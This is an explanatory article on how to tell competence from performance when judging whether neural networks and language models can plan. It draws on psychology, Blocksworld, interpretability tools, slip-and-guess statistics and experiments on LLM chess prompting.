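# Competence and performance in judging whether a neural network can plan

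## What competence, performance and planning mean

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that turns a starting situation into a desired one. Researchers can test whether a neural network can plan by giving it planning problems and scoring its answers. They can also examine its internal computation for lookahead, in which the network represents a later step and uses that representation to choose the current one.

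The two methods have often led to opposite conclusions. For years, language models, the networks behind chatbots, failed problems about stacking toy blocks, and a 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model was titled *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (An LRM, or large reasoning model, writes out its reasoning before it answers.) *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reported that a chess network represents the move it would make on its next turn, and that its choice for the present turn gets much worse when experimenters alter that representation. Other researchers have since found simple kinds of lookahead in language models too.

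The strongest language models can now solve hard planning problems when they reason in writing, and *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that they rival the best purpose-built planning programs. The general claim that language models cannot plan is therefore no longer true. Researchers still disagree about what a particular success or failure shows about a given model under the conditions of the test. Linguists and psychologists faced the same problem much earlier in studying people, babies and apes, and their vocabulary is useful here too.

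### Competence and performance

The distinction between competence and performance comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance is the speaker's actual use of it. Chomsky's theory concerned an ideal speaker-listener unaffected by memory limits, distractions and slips of the tongue. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan in mid-sentence, so linguists have to infer the rules a speaker knows from behavior that many other causes also shape.

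Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that anyone who compares people with machines needs the same distinction. A failure alone does not show whether someone lacks knowledge or has it but failed to use it. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows English, whereas a monolingual English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

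Psychologists have a method for telling competence from performance, which two of Firestone's cases illustrate. Babies drop their favorite toys without apparent concern, which might suggest that they do not expect unsupported objects to fall. But babies also have poor control of their hands. So experimenters removed the need to use hands and showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants stared measurably longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, which showed that they did expect unsupported objects to fall and that their clumsiness had hidden this.

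The second case had the opposite result. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but this may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but far fewer than children with similar experience, and he never acquired the syntax. Because he failed even when he didn't need to speak, it is safer to conclude that he lacked the ability, though some other obstacle could have been in the way.

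Firestone calls comparisons that allow for such obstacles "species-fair", and he draws three ways of making them from research on computer vision. One is to give the machine human limits. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a vision network mistake a cat for a dog, and many researchers took this as a sign that networks process images in a completely alien way. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would fool networks that received the image through a simulated retina. The changes that did so also made the cat look doglike to people.

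The reverse approach is to test people under the machine's limits. Some networks label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" with high confidence, but they can only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the same list, the participants agreed with the network more often than they would have by chance.

A fair comparison between people and networks sometimes requires different test materials for each. People's ability to recognize an object from a small patch of a photograph drops suddenly when the patch shrinks past a critical size. Funke and colleagues found the same sudden drop in networks when they selected patches to suit the networks. Networks had seemed to decline gradually in earlier tests, which used patches selected to suit people.

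Firestone accepts that some differences between humans and machines are differences in competence. Kim and colleagues trained nine vision networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance, although they easily learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another. None of the three adjustments explains that result, and Firestone treats it as the machine counterpart of Nim's case, at least for networks of that design.

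### A definition that leaves out knowledge

Firestone describes competence as what a system knows, but it is debatable whether a network knows anything. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) avoid this question in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They define performance as how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

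On this definition, a tester can credit a student with competence they lack, as when the student passes an exam by cheating, or miss competence they have, as when a well-prepared student panics and fails. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models mostly guard against the first error and neglect the second. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, likewise warn against both overstating and understating the similarities between AI systems, humans and other animals.

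An auxiliary factor is anything outside the tested ability that changes the score, such as the answer format or the time allowed. Masking occurs when an auxiliary factor makes a system fail even though it has the relevant mechanism. In mimicry, a system without the mechanism passes by other means.

Whether a network is competent at a task or only mimicking competence depends on how far its method generalizes, not on whether humans use the same method. Millière and Rathkopf compare a network that has learned a general way of adding numbers with one that holds a giant table of memorized sums. The first is competent at addition even if no human adds that way, but the second is not, because it has no answer for a sum outside the table.

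The weak point in the definition is the phrase "ideal conditions". A defender could blame every failure on conditions that fell short of ideal, and then no test would ever count against a system. Millière and Rathkopf propose identifying the parts of the system that produce its successes, then asking whether a failure came from those parts or from others. The cause is auxiliary only if the failure came from other parts. This rule is reasonable, but scores alone are not enough to apply it. Someone has to adjust the test, as the infant researchers did, or look inside the network.

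### A planning problem, worked through

Most tests of planning in language models use symbolic problems. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, list the attractions: a program can generate the problems from formal rules, vary their difficulty systematically and check the solutions. Each problem specifies an initial state (the facts that hold at the start), a set of actions, and a goal (the facts that must hold at the end). An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. In symbols, an action *a* is available in state *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and taking it produces the new state

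*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A plan is a sequence of actions in which each is available when its turn comes and after which every goal fact holds.

Blocksworld is a small example with blocks, a table and one hand. The version in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) has four actions:

- Pick up a block from the table, if nothing is on top of it and the hand is empty.
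- Put down on the table the block that the hand is holding.
- Stack the block in the hand on another block, if nothing is on top of that other block.
- Unstack a block from the block beneath it, if nothing is on top of it and the hand is empty.

Suppose a yellow block sits on a red one, a blue block stands alone on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on yellow, which can be reached in six moves.

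| Move | Why the rules allow it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack yellow from red | Hand empty, nothing on yellow | Hand holds yellow; red is clear |
| 2. Put down yellow | Hand holds yellow | All three blocks on the table |
| 3. Pick up blue | Hand empty, nothing on blue | Hand holds blue |
| 4. Stack blue on yellow | Hand holds blue, nothing on yellow | Blue on yellow; red on the table |
| 5. Pick up red | Hand empty, nothing on red | Hand holds red |
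| 6. Stack red on blue | Hand holds red, nothing on blue | Red on blue on yellow |

The problem is small, but a solver that considers only the present position can go wrong in two ways. It could put blue on yellow straight away, which achieves half the goal in two moves but buries red under both. Or it could move yellow to the table and then put red on blue, which achieves the other half but traps blue under red. After either mistake, the solver has to remove the block it just stacked, and the whole job takes at least ten moves.

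A language model receives a planning problem as text and answers in text. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark that includes Blocksworld problems, states the rules in English sentences and writes plans as lines such as "put down the yellow block". To score well, a model must find the right moves, but it must also read the rules correctly and write the moves in an acceptable form.

Even finding a plan may draw on more than one competence. Huang and colleagues fitted statistical models to the answers that several families of openly available language models gave to 1,040 planning questions, and two abilities explained the pattern better than one. The first, which they call operational reasoning, is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. In the example, that means recognizing that the hand cannot pick up the red block while the yellow one is on it. The second, structural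 enumeration, concerns which states can be reached at all and which facts every successful plan must make true at some point, such as the red block having nothing on it. Strength in one ability did little to make up for weakness in the other, so whether a model can plan may have a different answer for each.

### Planning in writing and planning inside the network

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It produces each token with a forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. The model then adds the new token to the text and runs again on the longer text to produce the next one.

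Planning could happen in two places. A model can reason in text before it answers, trying moves and rejecting them, and each reasoning token becomes input to later forward passes. Or it can plan in its activations, the numbers the network computes during a forward pass, without any of the planning appearing in the text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls this second kind "latent planning".

The difference between competence and performance affects what a test can show. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical results showing that transformers, the standard design for language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single forward pass, and that writing intermediate tokens extends what they can compute. They compare this to a student who fails a problem in mental arithmetic but solves it at once with pen and paper. When a model fails because it has to answer immediately, the failure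 may show only a limit on what it does without writing.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) proposes a strict definition of latent planning with two conditions. The first is forward planning, in which the model internally represents a word or concept more than one token ahead, and that representation causes the model to produce it. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write the words that lead up to that word or concept and make it fit.

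Their example is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", but the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the word that determines which is correct. If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write "an", that is backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already have a representation of Austin when it reaches "Texas", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" later. But the representation probably doesn't affect the word in between, since "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so this is forward planning alone.

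Hanna and Ameisen require a causal link because a model's future tokens can be predictable even when it isn't planning. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, an observer could probably predict many of the tokens that follow from its activations, whether or not it had planned them.

Of the two conditions, only backward planning matches lookahead, because in it a later step influences the present one. It is still much simpler than solving a Blocksworld problem. Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming takes one decision between two words, and the model need not compare alternative sequences or back out of a dead end. Evidence that a model makes such choices is therefore weak evidence that it could solve Blocksworld problems without writing anything down.

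### Three tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues trained one that identifies the best move for the chess network's next turn with 92% accuracy, on puzzles that the network solves. Such a result shows that the information is present, but *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), warns that the network may not use the information and that a powerful probe may have learned to solve the task itself.

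Activation patching tests for use. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ in some detail, copies an activation from one run into the other, and sees whether the output changes. Jenner and colleagues copied activations from a slightly altered chess position into the run on the original. When they did this at the square where the network's next-turn move would land, the average damage was equivalent to the probability of the correct present move falling from 50% to 13%. That shows that the network needed the information there. Copying in the other direction, from a run that succeeds into one that fails, tests whether the information is enough to restore the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues give the measure as

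effect = (*P*patched − *P*failing) / (*P*successful − *P*failing),

where each *P* is the probability of the right answer in that run. A value near 1 means that the copied activation restored nearly all of the lost performance.

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to push its output toward some property. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate it with a story in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away. If pushing the model's representation of Maxi's belief toward "green" makes the model answer that he will look in the green cupboard, the representation probably helps cause the answer. However, Hanna and Ameisen found that steering too hard can make a model produce the target word where it does not fit.

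### Mechanism and score

A system with a planning mechanism can pass or fail a test, and so can a system without one. Hanna and Ameisen's "a" or "an" test produced all four combinations within one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen-3. The largest model in which they traced the mechanism, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. It did worse when the experimenters switched off internal features that stand for the planned word. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also had such features but often wrote "a" where "an" was right; amplifying the features made "an" more likely. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, had very few of these features. They always wrote "a", so they got every "a" item right and every "an" item wrong.

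A test with only "a" items could not have distinguished the smallest model from the largest. Even a model that has a planning mechanism can pass an item without using it. Switching off the planning features had almost no effect on "a" items in any of the models, presumably because "a" is the more common word and a model will write it by default.

When the middle-sized models failed on "an" items, far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded, so part of the fault lay in the planning mechanism itself. Under Millière and Rathkopf's rule, that is not an auxiliary cause, so these models are not a clear case of masking. The chess network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) is a better candidate for masking because its learned preferences override its lookahead.

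Huang and colleagues had models judge whether candidate answers to planning questions were valid, and compared each judgment with that of a probe on the same model's activations. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model's output was wrong, and in 18% both were wrong. The average accuracies (66% for the probe, 50% for the output) imply that both were right in about 34% of cases and only the output was right in about 16%. The 32% do not necessarily show masking, because a correct probe shows only that the activations contain usable information about the answer, not that the model has a working planning mechanism. When the probe is wrong, the activations may still contain the information in a form the probe could not detect.

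| | Test passed | Test failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism present** | Qwen-3 14B writes "an" before "accountant", and does so less reliably without its planning features | Masking: a chess network computes the consequences of the right move, but learned preferences lead it to play another |
| **Mechanism absent** | Mimicry: Qwen-3 0.6B gets every "a" item right because it always writes "a" | Qwen-3 0.6B writes "a" where the coming word is "accountant" |

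## What a passed or failed test says about planning ability

A test result is evidence about an ability, and the more often the test misleads, the weaker that evidence is. A simple model from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities with tests, describes two kinds of misleading result. A slip is a wrong answer from someone who has the ability the question needs, and a guess is a right answer from someone who lacks it.

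*A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025) credits the model to Haertel in 1984 and to Junker and Sijtsma in 2001. Each question requires a set of skills, and a student either has all of them or does not. If *s* is the probability of a slip and *g* the probability of a guess, then

P(correct) = 1 − *s* for a student with all the skills, and *g* for any other student.

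*Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024), which uses the model on physics tests, counts any right answer from a student without the skills as a guess, whether or not the student chose it at random. Masking is therefore one kind of slip, and mimicry is one kind of guess.

The all-or-nothing rule suits planning fairly well, because strength in one of the two planning abilities that Huang and colleagues identified hardly makes up for weakness in the other. Under the rule, a model with only one of these abilities counts as lacking the skills for any problem that needs both.

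### What one result is worth

A clumsy test might fail 40% of the models that can plan and pass 10% of those that cannot, because they guess right. If 1,000 models take the test and half of them can plan, 300 of the models that can plan will pass, along with 50 of the others. A pass therefore raises the probability that a model can plan from 0.5 to about 0.86 (300 out of 350). Of the 650 models that fail, 200 can plan, so a failure lowers the probability only to about 0.31.

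Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answers for any starting probability *p*:

P(able | pass) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

P(able | fail) = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

Now suppose someone improves the test until able models fail only 5% of the time. Then 25 of them fail, alongside the same 450 others. A failure lowers the probability to about 0.05, even if the model's wrong answer is word for word the same as on the original test.

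| Slip | Guess | Probability of the ability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

The bottom two rows are for a yes-or-no question, which a model can get right half the time by luck. If slips are also common, as in the third row, neither a pass nor a fail is much evidence of whether the model can plan.

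*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses a measure called contraction to show how much a result reduces uncertainty. Contraction is 1 minus the ratio of the estimate's variance after the data to its variance before, so 0 means the data added nothing and 1 means they removed all uncertainty. For a yes-or-no ability, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the network has the ability. Contraction is about 0.15 for a failure on the clumsy test and about 0.80 for a failure on the improved one.

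Two researchers can reason correctly from the same failed test and still disagree, because the conclusion also depends on the starting probability. One who was 90% sure that a model could plan should still be 80% sure after it fails the clumsy test, while another who began at 10% should drop to about 5%.

The slip rate of 0.4 is only an illustration. Psychometricians do not usually know *s* and *g* in advance either, and *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) notes that they have to estimate them together with the distribution of skills. They can do this with data from a class of students who answer the same questions. A tester with one language model and one benchmark has much less data, and has to find out what could be causing slips (answer format, tokenization, too little computation, unfamiliar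 material) or guesses (shortcuts and memory).

### Many failures with one cause

Results from a longer test are easiest to combine as odds, the probability that the model has the ability divided by the probability that it lacks it. If the results are independent given whether the model has the ability, each failure on the clumsy test multiplies the odds by *s*/(1 − *g*), or 0.4/0.9, and each pass multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/*g*, which is 6. Starting from even odds, two failures lower the probability that the model has the ability to about 0.16, and ten lower it to about 0.0003.

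Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures have independent causes. The standard slip-and-guess model assumes that they do, so for a student with a given set of skills, a slip on one question doesn't change the probability of a slip on the next.

Suppose instead that an able model fails only because of the answer format, which defeats it either on all the questions (with probability 0.4) or on none. An able model that has failed once is then certain to fail again, and a model that cannot plan will very probably fail again too. The second failure therefore tells us little, and the probability that the model can plan stays near 0.31. (It is 0.33 if a model that cannot plan has an independent 10% chance of guessing each answer correctly.) If the bad format blocks lucky answers as well as skilled ones, a long run of failures moves the probability back up toward 0.5, because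 any model would fail such a test, so a score of exactly zero on several hundred questions is a good reason to inspect the questions.

Some recent definitions of capability rely on repetition, which helps only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability when the probability of solving it exceeds a threshold, so one lucky success does not qualify. A tester can estimate that probability by drawing a hundred answers to the same prompt, but a misleading prompt will affect all hundred and make the task look impossible for the model.

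*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed question as an observation rather than a diagnosis, since the cause may be ambiguous wording, unstable generation or an error in reading the answer. It defines capability as a stable pattern across groups of questions with similar conditions. Grouping averages out unstable generation, but a program that misreads every answer in the group will also produce a stable pattern. Ten questions in each of ten formats are therefore better evidence than a hundred in one format.

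### Inferring planning depth from human moves

It is crude to describe planning as an ability that someone either has or lacks, because people look ahead to different depths. Psychologists can't observe this depth directly, so they estimate it by adjusting a simulated planner until it makes the same moves as a given person.

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) simulates a player of four-in-a-row, an extended tic-tac-toe on a 4-by-9 board. The simulated player scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a line with the fourth square open. It then builds a tree of possible continuations. At each step it extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides and drops any move that scores too far below the best one. After each step it has a fixed probability of stopping and playing the move that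 looks best.

The simulated player also makes human-like mistakes. It randomly overlooks some patterns, its scores contain noise, and it occasionally moves without any calculation. These are in effect slips, and the researchers estimated how often they happened along with the player's other settings. For each person, they looked for the settings that best accounted for that person's moves. They then measured planning depth as the length of the line of best play in the trees that the simulated player built with those settings.

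In games between 40 people, the fitted player predicted 40.8% of the moves held back from the fitting, far more than random choice would. Versions without the tree did worse. The fitted trees also predicted how long people took to move and which squares they looked at, though less closely. This is useful support because neither measure was used in the fitting.

To study expertise, van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play against computer opponents over five sessions. Players' estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their Elo rating, which is based on game results, rose by 90 points. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention, with a small loss from the way players valued patterns. Planning depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

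A further experiment limited thinking time to 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. With more time, the players' estimated search depth increased but their playing strength did not. They also overlooked more patterns when they had 20 seconds, which the researchers suggest cancelled the benefit of the extra search. Someone who measured only playing strength would have missed the change in planning.

The fit assumes that each move is an independent choice, made by the same process with the same settings throughout a session, so it cannot represent a plan that a player forms on one move and carries out over the next three. It also assumes a fixed set of five kinds of pattern. If a player recognizes another kind, the fit could wrongly attribute the resulting moves to search. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that their result held under alternative versions of the simulated player, but they acknowledge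 that they cannot rule out other patterns. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) place the study in an old debate over whether experts mostly recognize patterns or mostly search ahead.

The absolute depth estimates depend most on the assumption that the simulated player stops searching at random. The fitted depths were between 4 and 6 moves, more than players reported and more than earlier studies had found. A player that stops at random often keeps searching after its choice has settled, whereas people tend to stop when more thought would not help. A version with a more sensible stopping rule gave lower depths, but the moves alone were not enough to determine exactly where the rule should stop the search. Estimated depth still rose with practice under a range of stopping rules, so the conclusion that practised players look further ahead than beginners is safer than the conclusion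 that anyone looks exactly five moves ahead.

Even a good estimate of planning depth describes the depth a person used, which may be less than the depth they could manage. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's first attempts at puzzles with simulated planners of depths 1 to 8. The best match was usually the planner with the minimum depth the puzzle required. People who plan one step ahead on an easy puzzle may be able to plan six ahead on a harder one.

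Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, adapted the method to language models that reason in writing. These models wrote down the moves they were considering, so the researchers did not need to infer the tree. They used GPT-5 to extract trees from 9,696 pieces of reasoning by 14 models. Average depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves across the models, and models that considered more first moves won more often. After the researchers controlled for the number of first moves considered, depth made no detectable difference to how often a model won.

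Chen and colleagues then asked which parts of the tree best predicted the move a model chose. For every model they fitted, a formula that scored only the position right after each candidate move predicted the choice better than one that used the whole tree. When only one formula was right, it was the first one 1,236 times and the whole-tree formula 512 times. Deleting selected paragraphs of the reasoning also indicated that the choice depended mostly on the shallow moves.

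These models wrote out deeper lookahead but made little use of it, so written reasoning that looks like planning is not enough to show that planning produced the move. The comparison with people is less well supported. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models search less deeply than people, whose estimated search depth is 4 to 6. But they counted only moves that the models named in writing, while the human figure comes from a simulated player that tends to search too long. They also had to leave out proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

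### Can every failure be excused?

The main objection to separating competence from performance is that a defender can call every failure a slip, so that no test ever counts against the model. In the slip-and-guess model, a failure on the clumsy test is completely uninformative only if the slip rate is 0.9, so that able models fail exactly as often as the others. But then they also pass exactly as often, so a pass is no evidence of ability either. A defender who wants to keep the successes as evidence has to claim that slips are common on the tests the model failed and rare on the tests it passed, and has to support that claim with something other than the scores themselves.

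The answer to the objection is to ask for such a reason and then test it. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. Someone who blames the format should therefore be able to say what is wrong with it before seeing how the model does without it. If the model succeeds once the obstacle is removed, the excuse was a good one. If it still fails, that excuse no longer holds, and the failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

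After a model fails the clumsy test, the probability that it can plan is 0.31. Suppose the tester then repairs the format, which lowers the slip rate to 0.05. A pass on the repaired test would raise the probability to about 0.81, and another failure would lower it to about 0.02. The repaired test can therefore count strongly against the claim that the model can plan.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a case from grammar in which the test conditions, rather than a lack of ability, explained language models' poor results. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat the models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. Lampinen noticed that the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When he gave the models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as the people or better.

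A repair has to lower the slip rate without raising the guess rate. A prompt that contains half the plan, or a format that offers two plans to choose from, reduces slips but also makes it easier to pass without being able to plan. Testers can check for this by giving the repaired test to a model that they have good reason to think lacks the ability. If that model now passes too, the repair has given away too much of the answer.

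Most of the disagreement is over whether the skill a model lacks is separate from the ability being tested. Lewis and Mitchell found that language models did worse on letter puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version required counting, which models did badly without a tool and which is arguably separate from analogy. It is much harder to explain away a failure in Blocksworld like this, because keeping track of which block is on which is part of planning.

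The linguist Roni Katzir took nearly the opposite view of slips. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, quote his claim that the behavior of language models "directly reflects their competence". He argued that more time helps people recover from a slip but doesn't help a language model. If so, models never slip, and a single failure shows that the model lacks the ability. His argument was a fair description of models that had to answer at once, but it doesn't fit models that reason in writing, whose answers often improve when they can write more.

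### When a model has a capability

The removal test still needs an account of what it is testing for. Philosophers have long analyzed a person's ability to do something as the fact that they would do it if they tried. The conditional analysis of model abilities adapts this idea to machine learning. On this account, a model can perform a task if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model was aiming at the task. Background conditions include the prompt, the tokenizer and the method of choosing tokens from the model's probabilities.

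A tester can check from behavior whether a model is "trying" to solve a task, in a sense that implies nothing about intentions. The output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. In the tower problem from the previous section, where the goal is red on blue on yellow, a model that has memorized the six-move plan will pass. If it gives the same six moves when the goal becomes blue on red on yellow, it was reciting the plan rather than solving the problem, so its original success does not count. A model that is solving the problem should also give an equally good plan when the prompt lists the blocks in another order.

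A model that fails on one bad prompt may still have the ability being tested, because another prompt may bring it out. Passing doesn't show that a model has the ability if the prompt gives away the answer. Different models may need different prompts, so a fair comparison may require departing from the usual practice of giving every model the same one.

The account is better at establishing abilities than at ruling them out. Testers can never try every set of conditions, so a verdict of "cannot" always rests on a limited search. They also discard outputs that were not attempts at the task, and if they discard most of the outputs, the rest are weak evidence. A model that garbles every difficult plan might then look competent on the few easy ones that remain. The account also has trouble with a model that developers have trained never to attempt a task, since it may be true both that the model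 would succeed if it tried and that nothing will make it try. Finally, two explanations may fit the same behavior, and someone then has to look inside the network to tell which is right.

Hu and Levy suggest looking for competence somewhere more definite, in the probabilities that a model assigns to strings of text. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English tests both its grammatical competence and its ability to report on that competence. A tester can measure the competence directly by giving the model "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word.

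Hu and Levy's four experiments compared measuring a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions. They tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The tasks were predicting a word, choosing the more plausible of two words, and judging grammar with sentences shown singly or in pairs. Direct measurement nearly always did as well as questioning or better. The further a question was from plain word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language does not prove that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. They propose that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all, the probabilities correspond to competence and the prompted answers to performance.

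Comparing the probabilities a model gives to two strings works well for testing grammar, because a good sentence and a bad one can differ by a single word. It is harder to use for planning. A tester could compare the probability of the correct six-move plan with that of the same plan with two moves swapped, but a problem may have many valid plans, and a model may give one string a higher probability because its wording is more common. A reasoning model might also give the right plan a low probability as an immediate answer and then produce it after a page of writing. Under the conditional analysis, that model would have the ability to plan, since permission to write is a background condition, even though the probabilities for an immediate answer would suggest that it did not.

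A model can also give the correct word the higher probability for the wrong reason. The smallest Qwen-3 model always wrote "a", so it presumably gave "a" the higher probability on every item and would pass all the "a" items by direct measurement too. Direct measurement is also often impossible with closed models because their developers withhold the probabilities. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 for that reason, and OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities for another of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

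In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) start with a diagram of which properties should determine the right answer. In "the chickens cross the road", the verb depends on whether the subject is plural, and an added phrase such as "a kind of bird" should make no difference. They then alter the model's internal representation of each property and compare the model's answers with those the diagram predicts. They define competence as the average agreement between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1.

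In Blocksworld, the diagram would show that a move's legality depends on which blocks are on top of which, not on their colors. A model that relied on the colors would score poorly even if it had answered every ordinary question correctly. The method needs a correct diagram, though, and a way to alter one property without disturbing the others, which is hard to guarantee. Davies and colleagues tried it on BERT and RoBERTa, two small older models, with 14 tasks about the meanings of words. Writing the diagram for a twenty-move plan would take much more work.

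## How instructions and answer formats change planning scores

To show planning ability on a test, a language model has to work out from the prompt what the tester wants, apply the right skill, and write the result in a form that the scoring program accepts. It can fail at any one of these steps even when it would have succeeded at the others. In the tower problem, the program would give a zero to a model that took "red on blue" as a description of the starting position, to one that treated the prompt as a story to continue and never used what it knows about stacking, and to one that found all six moves but wrote them as a paragraph when the program expects one per line.

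These failures add up in a long task. A model that avoids non-planning errors on 98% of its turns will get through 40 turns without one only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45).

Chess is the best-studied case because software can check separately whether a move is legal and how good it is.

### Chess from a bare list of moves

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives, whereas a chat model replies to messages. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave the new model the record of a game in PGN, the usual notation for chess games. The text listed the players' names and ratings, then the moves so far ("1. e4 e5 2."), and stopped where the next move belonged. The model beat Carlini, a casual player, and played at least a few thousand moves without making an illegal one. GPT-4, a chat model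 that is stronger in most other respects, could not finish a game against Carlini without making a few illegal moves.

Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, estimated the completion model's strength at about 1750 Elo. The two chat models tested tended to explain the game rather than make a move when they received the same PGN text. They played games after Acher told them to play as a grandmaster and sent the moves as separate messages, but they remained much less reliable than the completion model.

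The gap was still there a year later. The blogger Dynomight used the same prompt to ask a range of models to act as a grandmaster and choose the next move in standard notation, and played them against the chess program Stockfish on a low setting. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. The forum post *rauno's shortform* mentions an earlier finding by Adam Karvonen that many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came from illegal moves.

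Dynomight's next experiment showed that at least one chat model, GPT-4o, probably knew how to play chess, though a reader in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that chat models did not. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that changes to the prompt brought GPT-4o almost level with the completion model. The two changes that helped most were adding three examples of a game and a legal reply, and having the model repeat all the moves so far before it gave a new one. Three examples are too few to teach chess, so most of the skill must already have been in the model. Willison also cites an OpenAI paper disclosing that GPT-4's training data included PGN games, all by players rated 1800 or higher.

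It is less clear why repeating the moves helped. Repeating them recreates the kind of text that a completion model would continue, but it also gives the model many more forward passes before it answers, so some of the gain may have come from extra computation.

Experimenters also tried to remove the effect of the prompt by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow task. They presented the same games to the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo either as a single block of moves or as chat messages alternating between the user and the model. Before fine-tuning, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%, even among prompts that nearly always produced something in the form of a move. Fine-tuning removed most of the differences among the single-block prompts, and the models trained on them chose mostly the same moves. The models trained on alternating messages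 remained worse. None of the fine-tuned models matched gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which made illegal moves in about 0.1% of positions as White and 0.25% as Black.

This result is a problem for using fine-tuning to find the upper limit of what a model can do, because the measured limit depended on a formatting choice made beforehand. But the result may not generalize, since the experiment covered only one model and one game. OpenAI's fine-tuning service may also adjust a model only lightly, and more training data might have closed the gap.

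### Playing well and continuing the text

A completion model's task is to continue the text plausibly, and the most plausible move is not always the best one. Carlini demonstrated this with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move. The model responded by moving its own king out, as people often do when neither side is taking the game seriously. A player who wants to win should develop the other pieces instead.

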